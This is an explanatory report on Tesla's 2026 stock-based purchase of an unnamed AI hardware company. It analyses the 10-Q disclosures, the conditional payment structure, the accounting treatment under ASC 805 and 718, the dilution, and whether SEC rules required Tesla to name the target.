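# Tesla's 2026 purchase of an unnamed AI hardware company

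## What did Tesla disclose about the purchase, and when?

In April 2026 Tesla agreed to buy an AI hardware company for up to $2 billion, entirely in Tesla shares and share awards. AI hardware means the chips and machines used to train and run AI models. The purchase closed in the second quarter of 2026 at $1.95 billion, most of which still depended on conditions. Tesla did not name the company when it signed the agreement or when the purchase closed.

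Almost all the firm information about the deal comes from two short passages in Tesla's quarterly reports. Companies listed on a US stock exchange file these reports, called 10-Qs, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. A 10-Q contains the quarter's accounts, notes that explain them and a commentary by management. The accounts are unaudited, but the chief executive and chief financial officer each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing that would make its statements misleading. Musk and Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, both did so in April. On the points they cover, the passages are therefore much better evidence than anything outsiders have written about the deal.

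### Fifty words in Note 14

The agreement first appears in Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 31 March. A single fifty-word sentence makes up all of Note 14, "Subsequent Events", which covers events that happen after the closing date of the accounts but before the company issues them. Tesla signed the agreement in April, so the deal changed none of the March figures.

Taneja signed the filing on 22 April. The list of SEC filings in Equibles' *Tesla, Inc*, a page of stock market data, shows that Tesla filed it on 23 April, which is the date that counts for the public record. Tesla said only that the agreement was made in April, but the signature date means it was made by the 22nd.

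According to the sentence, Tesla would pay "up to $2.00 billion in Tesla common stock and equity awards". Common stock is the ordinary kind of share in a company, which anyone can buy on an exchange. Tesla had about 3.76 billion of these shares outstanding in mid-April. An equity award is a grant of shares, or of rights to shares, that the recipient earns over time or by meeting conditions. Companies mostly use equity awards to pay staff, so including them in the purchase price suggests that Tesla wanted the future work of the acquired company's people as well as what they had already built.

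Roughly $1.8 billion of the $2 billion came with two kinds of conditions. Service conditions require recipients to stay employed for a set time. Performance milestones are results that must be reached before an award is earned, and Tesla tied them to "the successful deployment of the company's technology". Tesla calls itself "the Company", with a capital C, throughout the filing, so the lowercase "company" here points to the acquired business. The milestones therefore concern the technology Tesla was buying, not its existing chips.

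Tesla did not explain what would count as deployment. In *Tesla (TSLA) quietly discloses $2 billion AI hardware company acquisition* (2026), the article that brought the deal to wider notice, Electrek inferred that nobody had yet deployed the technology at scale. The size of the conditional portion supports that guess, but Tesla's wording would also fit a product that already worked elsewhere but was not yet in Tesla's own cars or data centres.

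### What the results presentation left out

Each quarter, Tesla posts a slide deck of its results for shareholders, then its executives hold a webcast and take questions, and the company files its 10-Q afterward. Tesla posted its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) at about 3 p.m. Central Time on 22 April, according to Travis Axelrod, the head of investor relations, in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Electrek reported on 23 April that neither the deck nor the call mentioned the purchase. Gizmodo (2026) also covered the story and credited Electrek with reporting it first.

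The one-day gap between the results and the 10-Q means very little, since Tesla's filing record shows the same interval in October 2025 and in July and October 2026. The omission of the deal from the call is harder to explain as routine. Musk and Taneja both took part and dated their certifications of the 10-Q that same day, so the two executives best placed to describe the deal knew about it. Electrek called the omission "a deliberate choice", which seems right, but the motive is unclear. Its article suggested that the deal might not have been final, or that Tesla might have wanted to hide the target for competitive reasons or to avoid attention to dilution, the fall in each existing shareholder's percentage of a company when new shares are issued. Tesla's sentence about the deal does not favor any of these explanations.

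The same 10-Q describes another transaction of the same size in more detail. In March, Tesla invested $2.00 billion in SpaceX, the rocket company that Musk also runs. Tesla names SpaceX in the filing, gives the month, puts the stake at less than 1%, explains the accounting method, and lists the payment on its own line in the cash flow statement. Some of the extra detail is there because the investment was complete and had used cash during the quarter, and because dealings with a company linked to Tesla's chief executive call for separate disclosure. These reasons don't explain why Tesla named SpaceX but not the AI hardware company.

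Electrek's coverage is the fullest there is, and it overstates the concealment in a couple of places. The April article places the sentence behind the management discussion and the legal proceedings. In the filing it comes before the management discussion, on page 27, and has that page to itself. A later Electrek article puts the SpaceX stake and the purchase together as deals that Tesla disclosed in one vague sentence with no name, which is wrong about SpaceX, and the April article had said that the shareholder letter discussed that investment at length. The basic complaint survives both corrections. A ceiling of $2 billion was about four times the $477 million that Tesla earned for its common stockholders in the quarter, and Tesla spent fifty words on it. (Against total assets of $143.7 billion, it was about 1.4%, which makes the brevity look less strange.)

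### The closing in July

Tesla (2026) released its second-quarter results on 22 July. The narrative pages of its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) include a passage on computing for AI. It covers the chip factory that Tesla is building in Austin, Texas, and the company's wish for a reliable supply of logic and memory chips, but doesn't mention the acquired company.

The 10-Q followed on 23 July, according to Webull's *TESLA, INC. FORM 10-Q FOR THE QUARTER ENDED JUNE 30, 2026* (2026), a notice on a brokerage site. This report uses the notice only for the date, because it gives Tesla's quarterly revenue as $14.5 billion, about half the $28.2 billion that Tesla reported. Electrek's *Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal* (2026) quoted the filing's new passage a day later. Tesla had issued no press release about the closing.

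By July the deal had a final price. Tesla said it had "acquired an AI hardware company in an asset acquisition", meaning that its accounts treat the purchase as buying assets, not an operating business. It also described what it had bought for the first time, though in little detail. The table compares the wording of the two filings, using Electrek's quotations for the July filing.

| | April: 10-Q for the first quarter | July: 10-Q for the second quarter |
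|---|---|---|
| Status | Agreement signed in April 2026 | Purchase closed during the second quarter |
| Price | "up to $2.00 billion" | "$1.95 billion" |
| Means of payment | Tesla common stock and equity awards | Tesla common stock and equity awards |
| Conditional portion | "approximately $1.8 billion" | $1.73 billion |
| Type of transaction | "an agreement to acquire", with no accounting label | "an asset acquisition" |
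| What was bought | "an AI hardware company" | "an AI hardware company", with $222 million assigned to "a patent and related developed technology intangible asset" |
| Outlook for the milestones | No statement | Performance conditions "determined to be improbable" |

Tesla disclosed a price of "up to" $2 billion in April and $1.95 billion in July. It has not paid the full amount, because the recipients still have to earn $1.73 billion of it by meeting conditions, including one linked to successful deployment. The wording of those conditions did not change between April and July.

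The patent is the most concrete thing Tesla has disclosed about the acquired company. The filing refers to "a patent" in the singular. An established chip maker would normally own many patents, so the company may be young and have little formal intellectual property, although Tesla's accountants may have grouped several assets under one label.

The word "improbable" drew the most attention, and Electrek took it as close to an admission that the bet might fail. Tesla used the word for an accounting judgement, which it gave as its reason for recording no expense on the performance-based awards in the quarter. Whether that judgement is also strong evidence about the technology depends on how the accounting test works.

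The amounts and the word "improbable" describe Tesla's position in July. A company has to reassess the likelihood of such conditions each time it reports, and Tesla has reported once since then. Agent402's *Tesla, Inc. due diligence* (2026), a compilation of SEC records, shows a 10-Q for the third quarter, filed on 22 October 2026. Anyone relying on the July amounts or judgement should check them against that filing.

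US companies announce certain major events between quarterly reports on a separate form, the 8-K. By Agent402's count, Tesla filed nine in the twelve months to 20 November 2026. Eight report quarterly results or similar operating figures, and none was filed under the heading for a completed acquisition. Tesla instead disclosed the deal in its quarterly reports, the 10-Qs. This does not establish whether the rules required Tesla to disclose more.

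### What Tesla has not said

The April sentence and the July passage leave out most of what a buyer usually announces about a purchase of this size:

- The name of the acquired company, or of anyone who founded, owned or worked for it. Market speculation has centred on DensityAI, a chip startup formed mostly by former members of Tesla's Dojo team, which built the company's in-house training computer. As of July Tesla had confirmed nothing.
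- What the technology does. "AI hardware" could mean a complete processor, the links that carry data between chips, or a method of packaging several chips together, and Electrek listed all of these as possibilities in April.
- How many people joined Tesla. The service conditions imply that some did.
- What the milestones are, how many there are, and who decides whether the acquired company's technology has met them.
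- Any deadline, either for the milestones or for the period that staff must stay.
- How the conditional portion divides between service conditions and milestones. Tesla wrote "and/or", which allows for awards that need only continued employment, awards that need only a milestone, and awards that need both.
- The number of Tesla shares that the deal involves.
- Why Tesla wanted the company, or which of its products the technology is for.

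Tesla did not attach the purchase contract, which would answer several of these questions, to its April 10-Q. The only contract among the filing's exhibits covers stock options that Musk received in 2018. To keep the shares, he must stay on as chief executive, or in another senior role that the board approves, until 19 January 2028, and then hold them for five more years, except for sales to cover taxes. The 10-Q gives no date or definition of success for the $1.8 billion of conditional stock and awards in Note 14.

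## How is the $1.95 billion paid, and on what conditions?

According to Tesla's July figures, about $222 million of the price (11%) carries no conditions, and the other $1.73 billion (89%) is conditional.

Tesla valued the patent and related technology at $222 million. It did not separately state how much it paid without conditions, but subtracting the conditional $1.73 billion from the $1.95 billion total leaves $220 million, which is too close to $222 million to be a coincidence.

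Tesla is paying entirely in its own stock and equity awards, so the recipients don't know how many of the conditions they will meet or what a Tesla share will be worth when they do.

### Staying, deploying, or both

A service condition works through vesting, through which a recipient gains full ownership of an award. Suppose Tesla grants an engineer $4 million of shares that vest in four equal yearly parts. If she leaves after two years, she keeps $2 million of them and forfeits the rest, whether or not her project succeeded.

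Payment under a performance milestone depends on the result. If Tesla promises the same engineer $4 million when a chip enters service in its data centers, and the chip never does, she receives nothing, no matter how long she stayed.

An award can also require both meeting performance targets and staying at the company, as Musk's 2025 performance award does, according to Tesla's April 10-Q. The award has 12 parts of about 35.3 million shares each. Musk earns a part if Tesla's market value reaches a set level, starting at $2 trillion, and the company hits an operational target, such as delivering a million robots. Directors with no personal interest in the award must certify both. Musk must then stay in a senior role until 7.5 or 10 years after the grant, depending on when he earned the shares. If he leaves sooner, he loses them.

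Tesla's "and/or" wording does not specify how the conditional portion is split among these designs. If $1.5 billion of it requires only continued employment, the recipients could collect about $1.7 billion by staying, even if Tesla scraps the technology. If only $100 million does, they would get about $320 million if deployment failed.

At least some of the $1.73 billion depends on milestones, since Tesla referred in July to "performance-based awards". Other awards could still depend on service alone, so Electrek went further than Tesla's wording when it wrote that the money "only pays out if the tech actually deploys".

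The split also matters to outside investors in the acquired company, who can't meet a service condition because they don't work there. If most of the conditional portion requires employment, these investors had to share the unconditional $222 million with the founders and staff, and the headline price of nearly $2 billion is a poor guide to their return. They could have done much better if Tesla also gave them payments tied only to deployment.

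The incentive looks very large for the people who did join Tesla. The conditional portion of this purchase is almost as big as the $1.84 billion of expense that Tesla still had to record, at the end of March, on performance-based shares and options granted to employees other than Musk.

### What the recipients could end up with

The table covers three cases: the recipients meet no conditions, earn half of the conditional portion, or earn all of it. The calculations assume that the agreement fixed the number of shares and that every award is in whole shares. Stock options, which give a right to buy shares at a set price, would have to be valued differently.

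The middle price, $364, is roughly where Tesla traded after hours on 22 July, just after its second-quarter results, according to the Australian newspaper Shepparton News (2026). At that price, $1.95 billion buys about 5.4 million shares. The higher price, $405, is from mid-June. The lower price, $325, is about where the shares stood after the 13% fall that S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026) reported on 23 July.

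| Case | Shares received | Value at $325 | Value at $364 | Value at $405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition met | 0.6 million | $0.20 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Half of the conditional portion earned | 3.0 million | $0.97 billion | $1.09 billion | $1.21 billion |
| All of the conditional portion earned | 5.4 million | $1.74 billion | $1.95 billion | $2.17 billion |

Over this range, the value of the payout depends far more on whether the conditions are met than on the share price. But the fall in Tesla's share price alone would have cut the value of a full payout of 5.4 million shares by about $430 million between mid-June and 23 July. The recipients' exposure is probably greater than that, because they may have to wait years for some awards and the share price can change a lot in that time.

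The amount in the bottom row is the hardest to earn because it depends on meeting the milestones that Tesla judged "improbable" in July. Tesla did not apply that judgement to awards that require only continued employment.

Tesla could instead have fixed the dollar value and let the number of shares vary. Recipients who earned the full amount would get $1.95 billion at any share price. Tesla's existing shareholders would bear the price risk, because Tesla would have to issue more shares if the price fell, about 6.0 million at $325 compared with 4.8 million at $405. An agreement can also mix the two methods, for example by fixing dollar amounts at signing and converting them into a set number of shares at closing. Tesla has not disclosed which method it used.

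### From "up to $2.00 billion" to $1.95 billion

If the deal fixed the number of shares, that could explain the lower final price. A 2.5% fall in Tesla's share price between signing and closing, such as from $400 to $390, would have reduced a $2.00 billion package to $1.95 billion without any renegotiation. Tesla's shares often move that much within a few days.

This is a hypothesis, and the published figures allow only a weak test of it. A falling share price would shrink both parts of the price by the same percentage. On that assumption, working backward from the July figures gives about $1.77 billion for the conditional part at signing and about $228 million for the unconditional part. Tesla's April figure of "approximately $1.8 billion" is consistent with this, but it was rounded so heavily that it would also fit many other explanations.

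The words "up to" are a little awkward for the hypothesis that the number of shares was fixed, because a rise in Tesla's share price would then have pushed the package above $2.00 billion. The possibility that the recipients would fail to meet the conditions doesn't seem to explain the phrase either, since Tesla dropped it in July, when $1.73 billion was still conditional. The April wording reads more like a cap on an amount that the two sides would settle at closing.

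The amount could have come in under a cap for several ordinary reasons. Some of the acquired company's employees may have turned down jobs at Tesla, which would have reduced the awards. Purchase agreements also commonly adjust the price for the target's cash and debts on the closing day. A falling share price is a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require knowing the number of shares and the dates on which Tesla valued them.

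### The dilution, and the other 193 million shares

The deal would dilute existing shareholders very little. Adding 5.4 million shares to the 3.76 billion outstanding in April would increase the total by 0.14%, so someone who owned 1% of Tesla would own 0.9986% afterward. If the recipients meet none of the conditions, the increase would be about 0.6 million shares, or 0.016%.

In July, Electrek called the deal part of a "stock-fueled buying spree" and reported that Tesla's share count rose by roughly 198 million in the first half of 2026. It quoted Tesla's description of the new shares as issued for "equity incentive awards and acquisitions". Even a full payout for the acquired company would account for less than 3% of the increase in shares.

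Almost all of the rest came from Musk. In June he exercised the stock options Tesla had granted him in 2018, according to *Elon Musk Exercises 2018 Stock Options Award, Boosts Stake In EV Giant* (Ashraf, 2026), published on the investor site Stocktwits. Tesla had prepared for this in the spring by filing a *Form S-8* (2026), which registers shares for employee plans, to cover the 303,960,630 shares the options entitled him to buy.

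Musk's price was $23.34 a share, or about $7.1 billion in total, which he paid in shares instead of cash. Electrek explained in June that Tesla withheld 17,531,857 of the shares, valued at $404.66 each, and gave Musk the remaining 286,428,773. Those shares are restricted but already count toward Tesla's total share count. An ownership statement for Musk on Tesla's investor site (Tesla, 2026) adds them to the April share count to calculate his 19.9% stake.

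That is more than the total increase of 198 million because Musk forfeited a block of restricted shares on 21 April. Tesla had given him those shares in August 2025 as an interim award, and the board reasoned that he should not benefit from both that award and the 2018 options.

The size of the forfeited block follows from the March accounts in Tesla's 10-Q. The company had 3,755 million shares outstanding but used an average of only 3,234 million to calculate basic earnings per share, a measure that leaves out restricted shares still subject to conditions. The gap is 521 million. Musk's 2025 performance award accounts for 424 million of it, which leaves about 97 million for the interim award. The whole increase then breaks down roughly like this:

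| Cause | Change in shares, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Musk's exercise of his 2018 options, after shares withheld | +286 million |
| Musk's forfeited interim award | about −97 million |
| Other employee awards in the first quarter | +4 million |
| Everything else in the second quarter, including any shares for the acquired company | about +5 million |
| Total | about +198 million |

The 5 million in the fourth row is what remains after subtracting the others, so it could easily be off by a million or more. Tesla issued about 4 million shares to employees in each of the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the second quarter of 2026 was similar, only a million or so shares are left for the acquired company, which is much closer to the 0.6 million of the unconditional part than to the full 5.4 million. Tesla may therefore have granted most of the conditional part in a form that adds shares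 only as people earn them.

The arithmetic doesn't support Electrek's conclusion that shareholders were "diluting themselves by hundreds of millions of shares to fund deals" they couldn't see. The acquired company accounts for at most a few million shares, and Tesla paid cash for its SpaceX stake, the other deal Electrek had in mind. The share count also hasn't kept climbing at that rate. Tesla had 3,953 million shares outstanding on 15 October, only about 4 million more than the June total implied by Electrek's figure.

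The same article cited an 80% rise in stock-based compensation, the expense a company records for paying staff in its own shares. That rise started before the purchase. The expense was already up that much in the first quarter, from $573 million to $1.03 billion, and Musk's 2025 performance award contributed $260 million of it.

Musk's option exercise diluted other owners, but investors could expect it because companies publish a diluted share count alongside the basic one. The diluted count includes most of the shares that option holders could profitably buy. Tesla's was 3,538 million in the first quarter, 304 million above the basic count, and Musk's 2018 options would explain nearly all of that difference.

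### Why pay in stock with $44.7 billion available?

Tesla could easily have paid cash. At the end of March it held $44.74 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 23 times the price, and had an unused $5 billion credit line. The company has not explained its choice, so its reasons can only be inferred from the structure of the deal and from buyers' usual motives.

Retaining the engineers is the explanation that best fits the deal's structure. Engineers who have just sold their startup can often afford to leave, and a hardware design that nobody has finished deploying may be worth little without the people who understand it. Electrek described the terms as the hallmarks of an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. With 89% of the price conditional, that seems a fair description, though Tesla also got a patent. A cash bonus can also require staff to stay,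 so retention explains the conditions better than it explains the choice of shares. Shares can rise in value, which may appeal to people who gave up a stake in a startup.

Sharing risk is a related motive. The sellers of a young hardware company know more than the buyer does about whether its technology works. If they accept payment that depends on deployment, they show some confidence in it, and Tesla loses less if they are wrong. Most of this effect comes from the milestones rather than from the shares. At $364 a share, Tesla was worth around $1.4 trillion, and one hardware team can barely affect the price of a company that size, so owning the shares gives its members little extra reason to make their project succeed.

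Saving cash is a weaker explanation than it looks. Tesla did plan more than $25 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as factories and data centers) in 2026, though it lowered that to more than $20 billion in October, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*. In the second quarter, it spent $1.1 billion more on operations and capital projects than its operations brought in. But $1.95 billion is only about 4% of the cash and short-term investments Tesla held at the end of March, even after it had paid cash for its SpaceX stake. By the end of September, those holdings had risen to $45.4 billion. Tesla would also have paid most of the price for the acquired company later, as people met the conditions.

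Tax may have mattered to the sellers. Under US law, owners who exchange their company's shares for the buyer's can often postpone tax on the gain until they sell the new shares, if the deal meets certain tests. Owners who take cash generally owe the tax straight away. Most of this price probably doesn't qualify for this delay, because US law usually taxes awards that depend on continued employment as wages when they vest. Tesla has given no details of the tax treatment.

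Issuing $1.95 billion of new shares costs Tesla's existing owners as much as paying $1.95 billion in cash, because it gives that much of their company to the recipients. Either way, a full payout costs someone with $10,000 in Tesla shares about $14, in return for a proportional share of whatever the acquired company turns out to be worth.

Paying in stock is cheaper than paying in cash only if the shares are overpriced when Tesla hands them over. The top reader comment under Electrek's July article called it rational for Tesla to spend "overpriced shares". But if the agreement fixed the number of shares and the share price doubled before the awards vested, a full payout would cost Tesla's shareholders about $3.9 billion, twice the cost of paying in cash.

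## Why do Tesla's accounts show only $222 million of it?

Tesla's accounts show $222 million because that is about what it paid unconditionally. US accounting rules treat most or all of the other $1.73 billion as pay for work the recipients haven't done yet. A company records such pay as an expense as people earn it. If an award also depends on deploying the technology, the company starts recording the expense only once it considers deployment likely, and in July Tesla did not consider it likely.

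The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose standards the SEC recognizes, writes these rules and publishes them as numbered topics in its Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). ASC 805 covers the purchase of companies, and ASC 718 covers pay in shares.

### How a whole company can count as one asset

Tesla reported the purchase as an asset acquisition, the category for buying a building, a license or a patent. In a business combination, the other category, the buyer acquires an operating business. Buying every share of a company can still be an asset acquisition if the company contains little of value besides one asset.

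ASC 805 starts with a screening test that the FASB added in 2017, after complaints that the old definition of a business was so broad that it included purchases of single properties and single drug candidates. The buyer estimates the fair value of all the assets it has gained, which is roughly what they would sell for in an ordinary sale. The estimate excludes cash and some tax items, and debts aren't subtracted. If substantially all of the total comes from one identifiable asset or a group of similar ones, the purchase is an asset acquisition and the analysis ends there. The FASB gave no percentage for "substantially all", but accountants commonly look for about 90%.

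A patent and the related know-how can count as one asset. In one of the FASB's worked examples, a drug company buys a legal entity that holds a late-stage compound, along with the formulas, designs and procedures for finishing the tests. The compound and the know-how count as a single asset, so the entity is not a business. Tesla likewise describes a patent and related technology as one intangible asset.

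When the value lies in several different assets, the company counts as a business if it combines an input, such as a chip design, with a substantive process for turning that input into products. If the company has no sales yet, the process must include an organized workforce with the right skills. A startup with a chip design and a team of engineers would often qualify as a business, so Tesla most likely arrived at its label through the screen. This means the label is not evidence that Tesla bought a patent without a team.

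The category affects what the buyer records in its accounts. Goodwill, which appears in the table below, is the part of the price that the buyer can't assign to any identifiable asset.

| Item | What the buyer does in an asset acquisition | What the buyer does in a business combination |
|---|---|---|
| Price above the value of the identifiable assets | Spreads it across the assets | Records it as goodwill |
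| Fees for lawyers and advisers | Adds them to the cost of the assets | Expenses them at once |
| Unfinished research | Expenses it at once, unless it has another future use | Records it as an asset |
| Future payments that count as price | Usually waits until it owes them or they become likely | Estimates and records them on the closing day |
| Disclosure | Gives little detail | Gives much more, if the purchase is material |

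Tesla recorded the $222 million as an asset and called the technology "developed", which gives a small clue about its state. If Tesla had regarded the technology as unfinished research with no other use, it would have had to expense the $222 million immediately, reducing its second-quarter operating income from the $398 million Electrek reported to $176 million. Tesla must therefore have considered the technology either past the research stage or useful in more than one project. That fits a working design that nobody had yet deployed at scale, although the accounting label doesn't prove that a chip performs well.

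Tesla's balance sheet for the end of September has no separate line for intangible assets, so the patent is presumably included in the $12.6 billion of "other non-current assets". The patent makes up about 0.14% of Tesla's total assets of $157.5 billion. Tesla will expense its cost over the technology's useful life, which would mean about $11 million a quarter if that life were five years.

### Price or pay

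The founders of a startup often go to work for the buyer. A buyer could abuse this by calling their pay for years of future work part of the purchase price, which would keep the cost out of its wage bill. ASC 805 prevents this by treating a payment as pay for later work if the seller automatically forfeits it by leaving the job, whatever the contract calls it.

Suppose a founder sells her company for $10 million at closing and another $30 million if she still works for the buyer three years later. The buyer records the $10 million as the purchase price and the $30 million as pay, at $10 million a year.

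If she could leave and still collect the $30 million, the answer would be less clear. Accountants would check whether her salary is reasonable without the extra money, whether investors who didn't join the buyer receive as much per share as she does, and whether the payment formula looks more like a way of valuing a company or a bonus plan. The FASB wrote this guidance for business combinations, but accountants generally apply it to asset acquisitions too.

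Tesla appears to have followed it. The asset's recorded value almost exactly matches the unconditional part of the price, and Tesla classes any expense on the performance-based awards as stock-based compensation, a form of staff pay.

The $222 million could still grow if Tesla promised an outside investor shares that depend only on deployment, not on working at Tesla. Those shares would probably count as part of the purchase price, and Tesla would add their value to the cost of the patent once it owed them or considered it likely that it would owe them.

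Whether the conditional $1.73 billion counts as price or pay also affects whether the acquired company counts as a business, because the total in the FASB's screen includes any price above the value of the identifiable assets. If the whole $1.73 billion had counted as price, the patent would have made up only about 11% of a $1.95 billion total. An accountant would have discounted the $1.73 billion for the chance of missing the milestones, which would have raised the percentage, but probably not close to 90%. The purchase would then very likely have been a business combination, perhaps with more than a billion dollars of goodwill. With the conditional portion treated as pay, the patent is nearly the entire total. Tesla rounded both of its published amounts, so the unconditional part could be anywhere from $210 million to $230 million, and $222 million is at least 96% of that.

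The $222 million is a poor measure of what the technology is worth. In an asset acquisition, the buyer records assets at what it paid for them. When one asset accounts for nearly all of the unconditional price, its recorded value mostly reflects how much of the payment the two sides agreed to make at closing and how much they left for later. Electrek wrote that Tesla had assigned "just $222 million of hard value" to its purchase, which makes the figure sound like an appraisal.

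Under ASC 718, a company generally values share awards at the share price on the grant date, without deducting for the chance that recipients will leave or miss a milestone. The $1.73 billion is therefore most likely the value of the awards if every recipient earns the full award, so the $1.95 billion isn't an estimate of the eventual cost either.

### What "improbable" means

Under ASC 718, a company records the cost of an award with a performance condition only when it is probable that the recipients will meet the condition. The definition of "probable" comes from ASC 450, which covers uncertain losses, and means "likely to occur". ASC 450 calls an event "reasonably possible" if its chance is more than remote but less than likely, and "remote" if its chance is slight.

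The FASB attached no percentages to these terms, but accountants usually put the threshold for "probable" at around 70% to 80%. Below that threshold, a company records no expense, whether it gives its engineers a 60% chance of success or a 5% chance.

"Improbable" isn't one of the defined terms. Tesla most likely used it to mean "not probable", which says only that it judged the chance of deployment to be still below the accounting threshold. That chance could be anywhere from almost zero to better than even. Electrek took the word in its ordinary sense of "unlikely". It called the word Tesla's "own assessment" of the milestones and concluded that Tesla was "all but conceding it may not pan out".

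Electrek does have a case. Tesla chose the stronger word when it could have written "not probable". It also made the judgement within about three months of agreeing to buy the technology, presumably soon after examining it closely. And Tesla has some control over the outcome, because it can put the hardware into its own data centers or products. A company waiting for a regulator to approve a drug has much less control, which is why companies usually treat approval as not probable until it arrives.

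Tesla has previously met targets that its accounts did not treat as probable. At the end of 2018, it linked most of the cost of Musk's 2018 stock options to operational milestones that it did not yet consider probable. It later met enough of them for Musk to earn the full award. The comparison is only partial, because those milestones concerned revenue and profit rather than a new piece of hardware.

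However, Tesla doesn't treat every ambitious target as improbable. Musk's 2025 award also depends on operational milestones, and Tesla recorded $260 million of expense for it in the first quarter. Under ASC 718, Tesla could do that only if it considered at least one of the milestones probable.

Differences between the targets may explain why Tesla judged them differently. One of Musk's 2025 targets is to deliver 20 million cars in total. Tesla had passed 10 million by October, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Tencent News. Tesla can project car deliveries from a long sales record. It has no comparable record for the first deployment of someone else's hardware, so it could reasonably wait until testing is well advanced before calling that deployment "probable".

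The judgement also helped Tesla's reported profit. Spreading $1.73 billion evenly over four years would cost $108 million a quarter, or 27% of its second-quarter operating income. There is no sign that this influenced Tesla, but a company in that position has little reason to hurry to judge the outcome "probable", and admitting failure would normally hurt it.

Tesla's judgement is decent evidence that deployment was neither imminent nor routine in July, but weak evidence that deployment will fail, because the same word would apply to a project that Tesla's engineers expected to succeed.

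### An example with invented terms

Tesla has not disclosed a schedule for the awards, so the terms of this example are invented. Suppose all $1.73 billion depends on both four years of employment and a successful deployment. Tesla considers deployment improbable until the end of the second year, when it judges it probable because tests have gone well. All the employees stay for the four years, and the deployment succeeds.

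Tesla then has to record a catch-up expense. The engineers have worked half of the four years, so Tesla expenses half of the awards in a single quarter and spreads the rest over the remaining two years.

| Quarter after closing | Tesla's judgement | Expense in each quarter | Total expense so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Improbable | $0 | $0 |
| 8 | Probable | $865 million | $865 million |
| 9 to 16 | Probable | $108 million | $1.73 billion by quarter 16 |

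The $865 million catch-up is about 2.2 times Tesla's operating income for the second quarter of 2026, which was $398 million. It would turn a quarter like that into an operating loss of $467 million. Operating income rose to $718 million in the third quarter, according to 苏, but the same charge would still have produced a loss of $147 million.

Good news about the technology sharply reduces Tesla's reported profit for the quarter, because Tesla has to record two years of pay at once. Conversely, if Tesla decided after the third year that deployment had become improbable again, it would cancel the roughly $1.3 billion of expense it had recorded by then, and its reported profit would jump. If deployment never became probable, Tesla would record no expense for the awards, only the engineers' ordinary salaries, even after they had worked for four years.

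A real agreement would probably have several milestones, which would split the catch-up expense into smaller amounts. If a quarter of the awards depended on one milestone that became probable after two years, the catch-up for that milestone would be about $216 million.

None of this would use any cash. Tesla's stock-based compensation for the third quarter was $1.17 billion, more than its net income of $0.80 billion. In his breakdown of the quarter, Lambert adds this compensation back when calculating the cash from Tesla's operations. The expense also usually stays at the value on the grant date, so if the agreement fixed the number of shares, a later rise in the share price would cost Tesla's other shareholders money that never appears as an expense.

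### Was there a change by October?

The third-quarter 10-Q was Tesla's first chance to revise the judgement. A revision would appear in the notes to those accounts, but readers can also check for one indirectly using the total for stock-based compensation.

Tesla recorded $2.18 billion of this expense in the first half of the year, according to Electrek, including $1.03 billion in the first quarter. The second-quarter expense was therefore about $1.15 billion, and the third-quarter total of $1.17 billion was only about $20 million higher.

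If Tesla had moved the full $1.73 billion to "probable" by the end of September, on a four-year schedule, it would have recorded a catch-up of between $110 million and $190 million, depending on when in the second quarter the purchase closed. The $20 million increase is too small to include that, unless the expense on other awards fell sharply in the same quarter. Tesla probably didn't change its view of the awards as a whole, though it could have changed its view of one small milestone without a visible effect on the total.

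It is also unclear whether Tesla is already expensing part of the conditional portion. If an award requires only continued employment, the company doesn't have to judge whether milestones will be met, so it starts recording the expense when the recipient starts work. Electrek wrote that Tesla "recorded nothing" for the second quarter, but the sentence it quoted from the filing covers only the performance-based awards.

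Tesla could have been expensing service-only awards since the closing. If such awards made up $500 million of the $1.73 billion and vested over four years, the expense would be about $31 million a quarter. That would be less than 3% of Tesla's stock-based compensation, too small to pick out from the total.

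## Did Tesla have to name the company?

Tesla probably didn't have to name the company. Several US rules can force a buyer to identify a company it acquires, but most apply only to deals above a certain size, which for a company as big as Tesla is far more than $2 billion. The main exception is a rule on material agreements, which has no fixed threshold. Tesla had to judge whether the deal was important enough for that rule to apply, and it seems to have decided that it wasn't.

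The table compares the deal with each rule. It uses total assets of $143.7 billion and 3.756 billion shares, both from Tesla's April 10-Q, and a share price of $364. At that price, Tesla was worth about $1.37 trillion, and $2.00 billion would buy about 5.5 million shares.

| Rule | What triggers it | Threshold for Tesla | This deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.01 | Signing a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business | No fixed amount | Left to Tesla's judgement |
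| Form 8-K, Item 2.01 | Completing a purchase of assets for more than 10% of total assets | $14.4 billion | $1.95 billion (1.4%) |
| Form 8-K, Item 3.02 | Selling unregistered shares equal to at least 1% of those outstanding | 37.6 million shares | About 5.5 million (0.15%) |
| Regulation S-X, Rule 3-05 | Buying a business that exceeds 20% on any of three size tests | $273 billion, on the test that uses the price | $2.00 billion (0.15%) |
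| ASC 805 | Completing a material business combination | No fixed amount | Tesla reported an asset acquisition |
| Nasdaq Rule 5635(a) | Issuing shares equal to at least 20% of those outstanding to buy a company | 751 million shares | About 5.5 million (0.15%) |

A different share price would hardly change this. At the 22 May close of $426.01, listed in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q2 2025 Earnings Report*, Tesla was worth $1.6 trillion and the deal was about 0.13% of that.

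### Completed purchases and new shares

A company that completes the purchase of a "significant amount of assets" must file an 8-K identifying the seller within four business days. Deloitte's guide *C.5 SEC Reporting Considerations Related to Asset Acquisitions* quotes the test for significance, which is that the price or the book value of the assets must exceed 10% of the buyer's total assets. Tesla's purchase would have had to be more than seven times as large to meet this test. The requirement also could not have applied in April, because SEC staff guidance confirms that it applies when a purchase closes, not when it is signed.

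Because the threshold is a percentage of the buyer's total assets, whether a purchase must be disclosed depends on the buyer's size. A company with $15 billion in total assets would have spent 13% of that on this deal, and would have had to identify the seller within days of closing.

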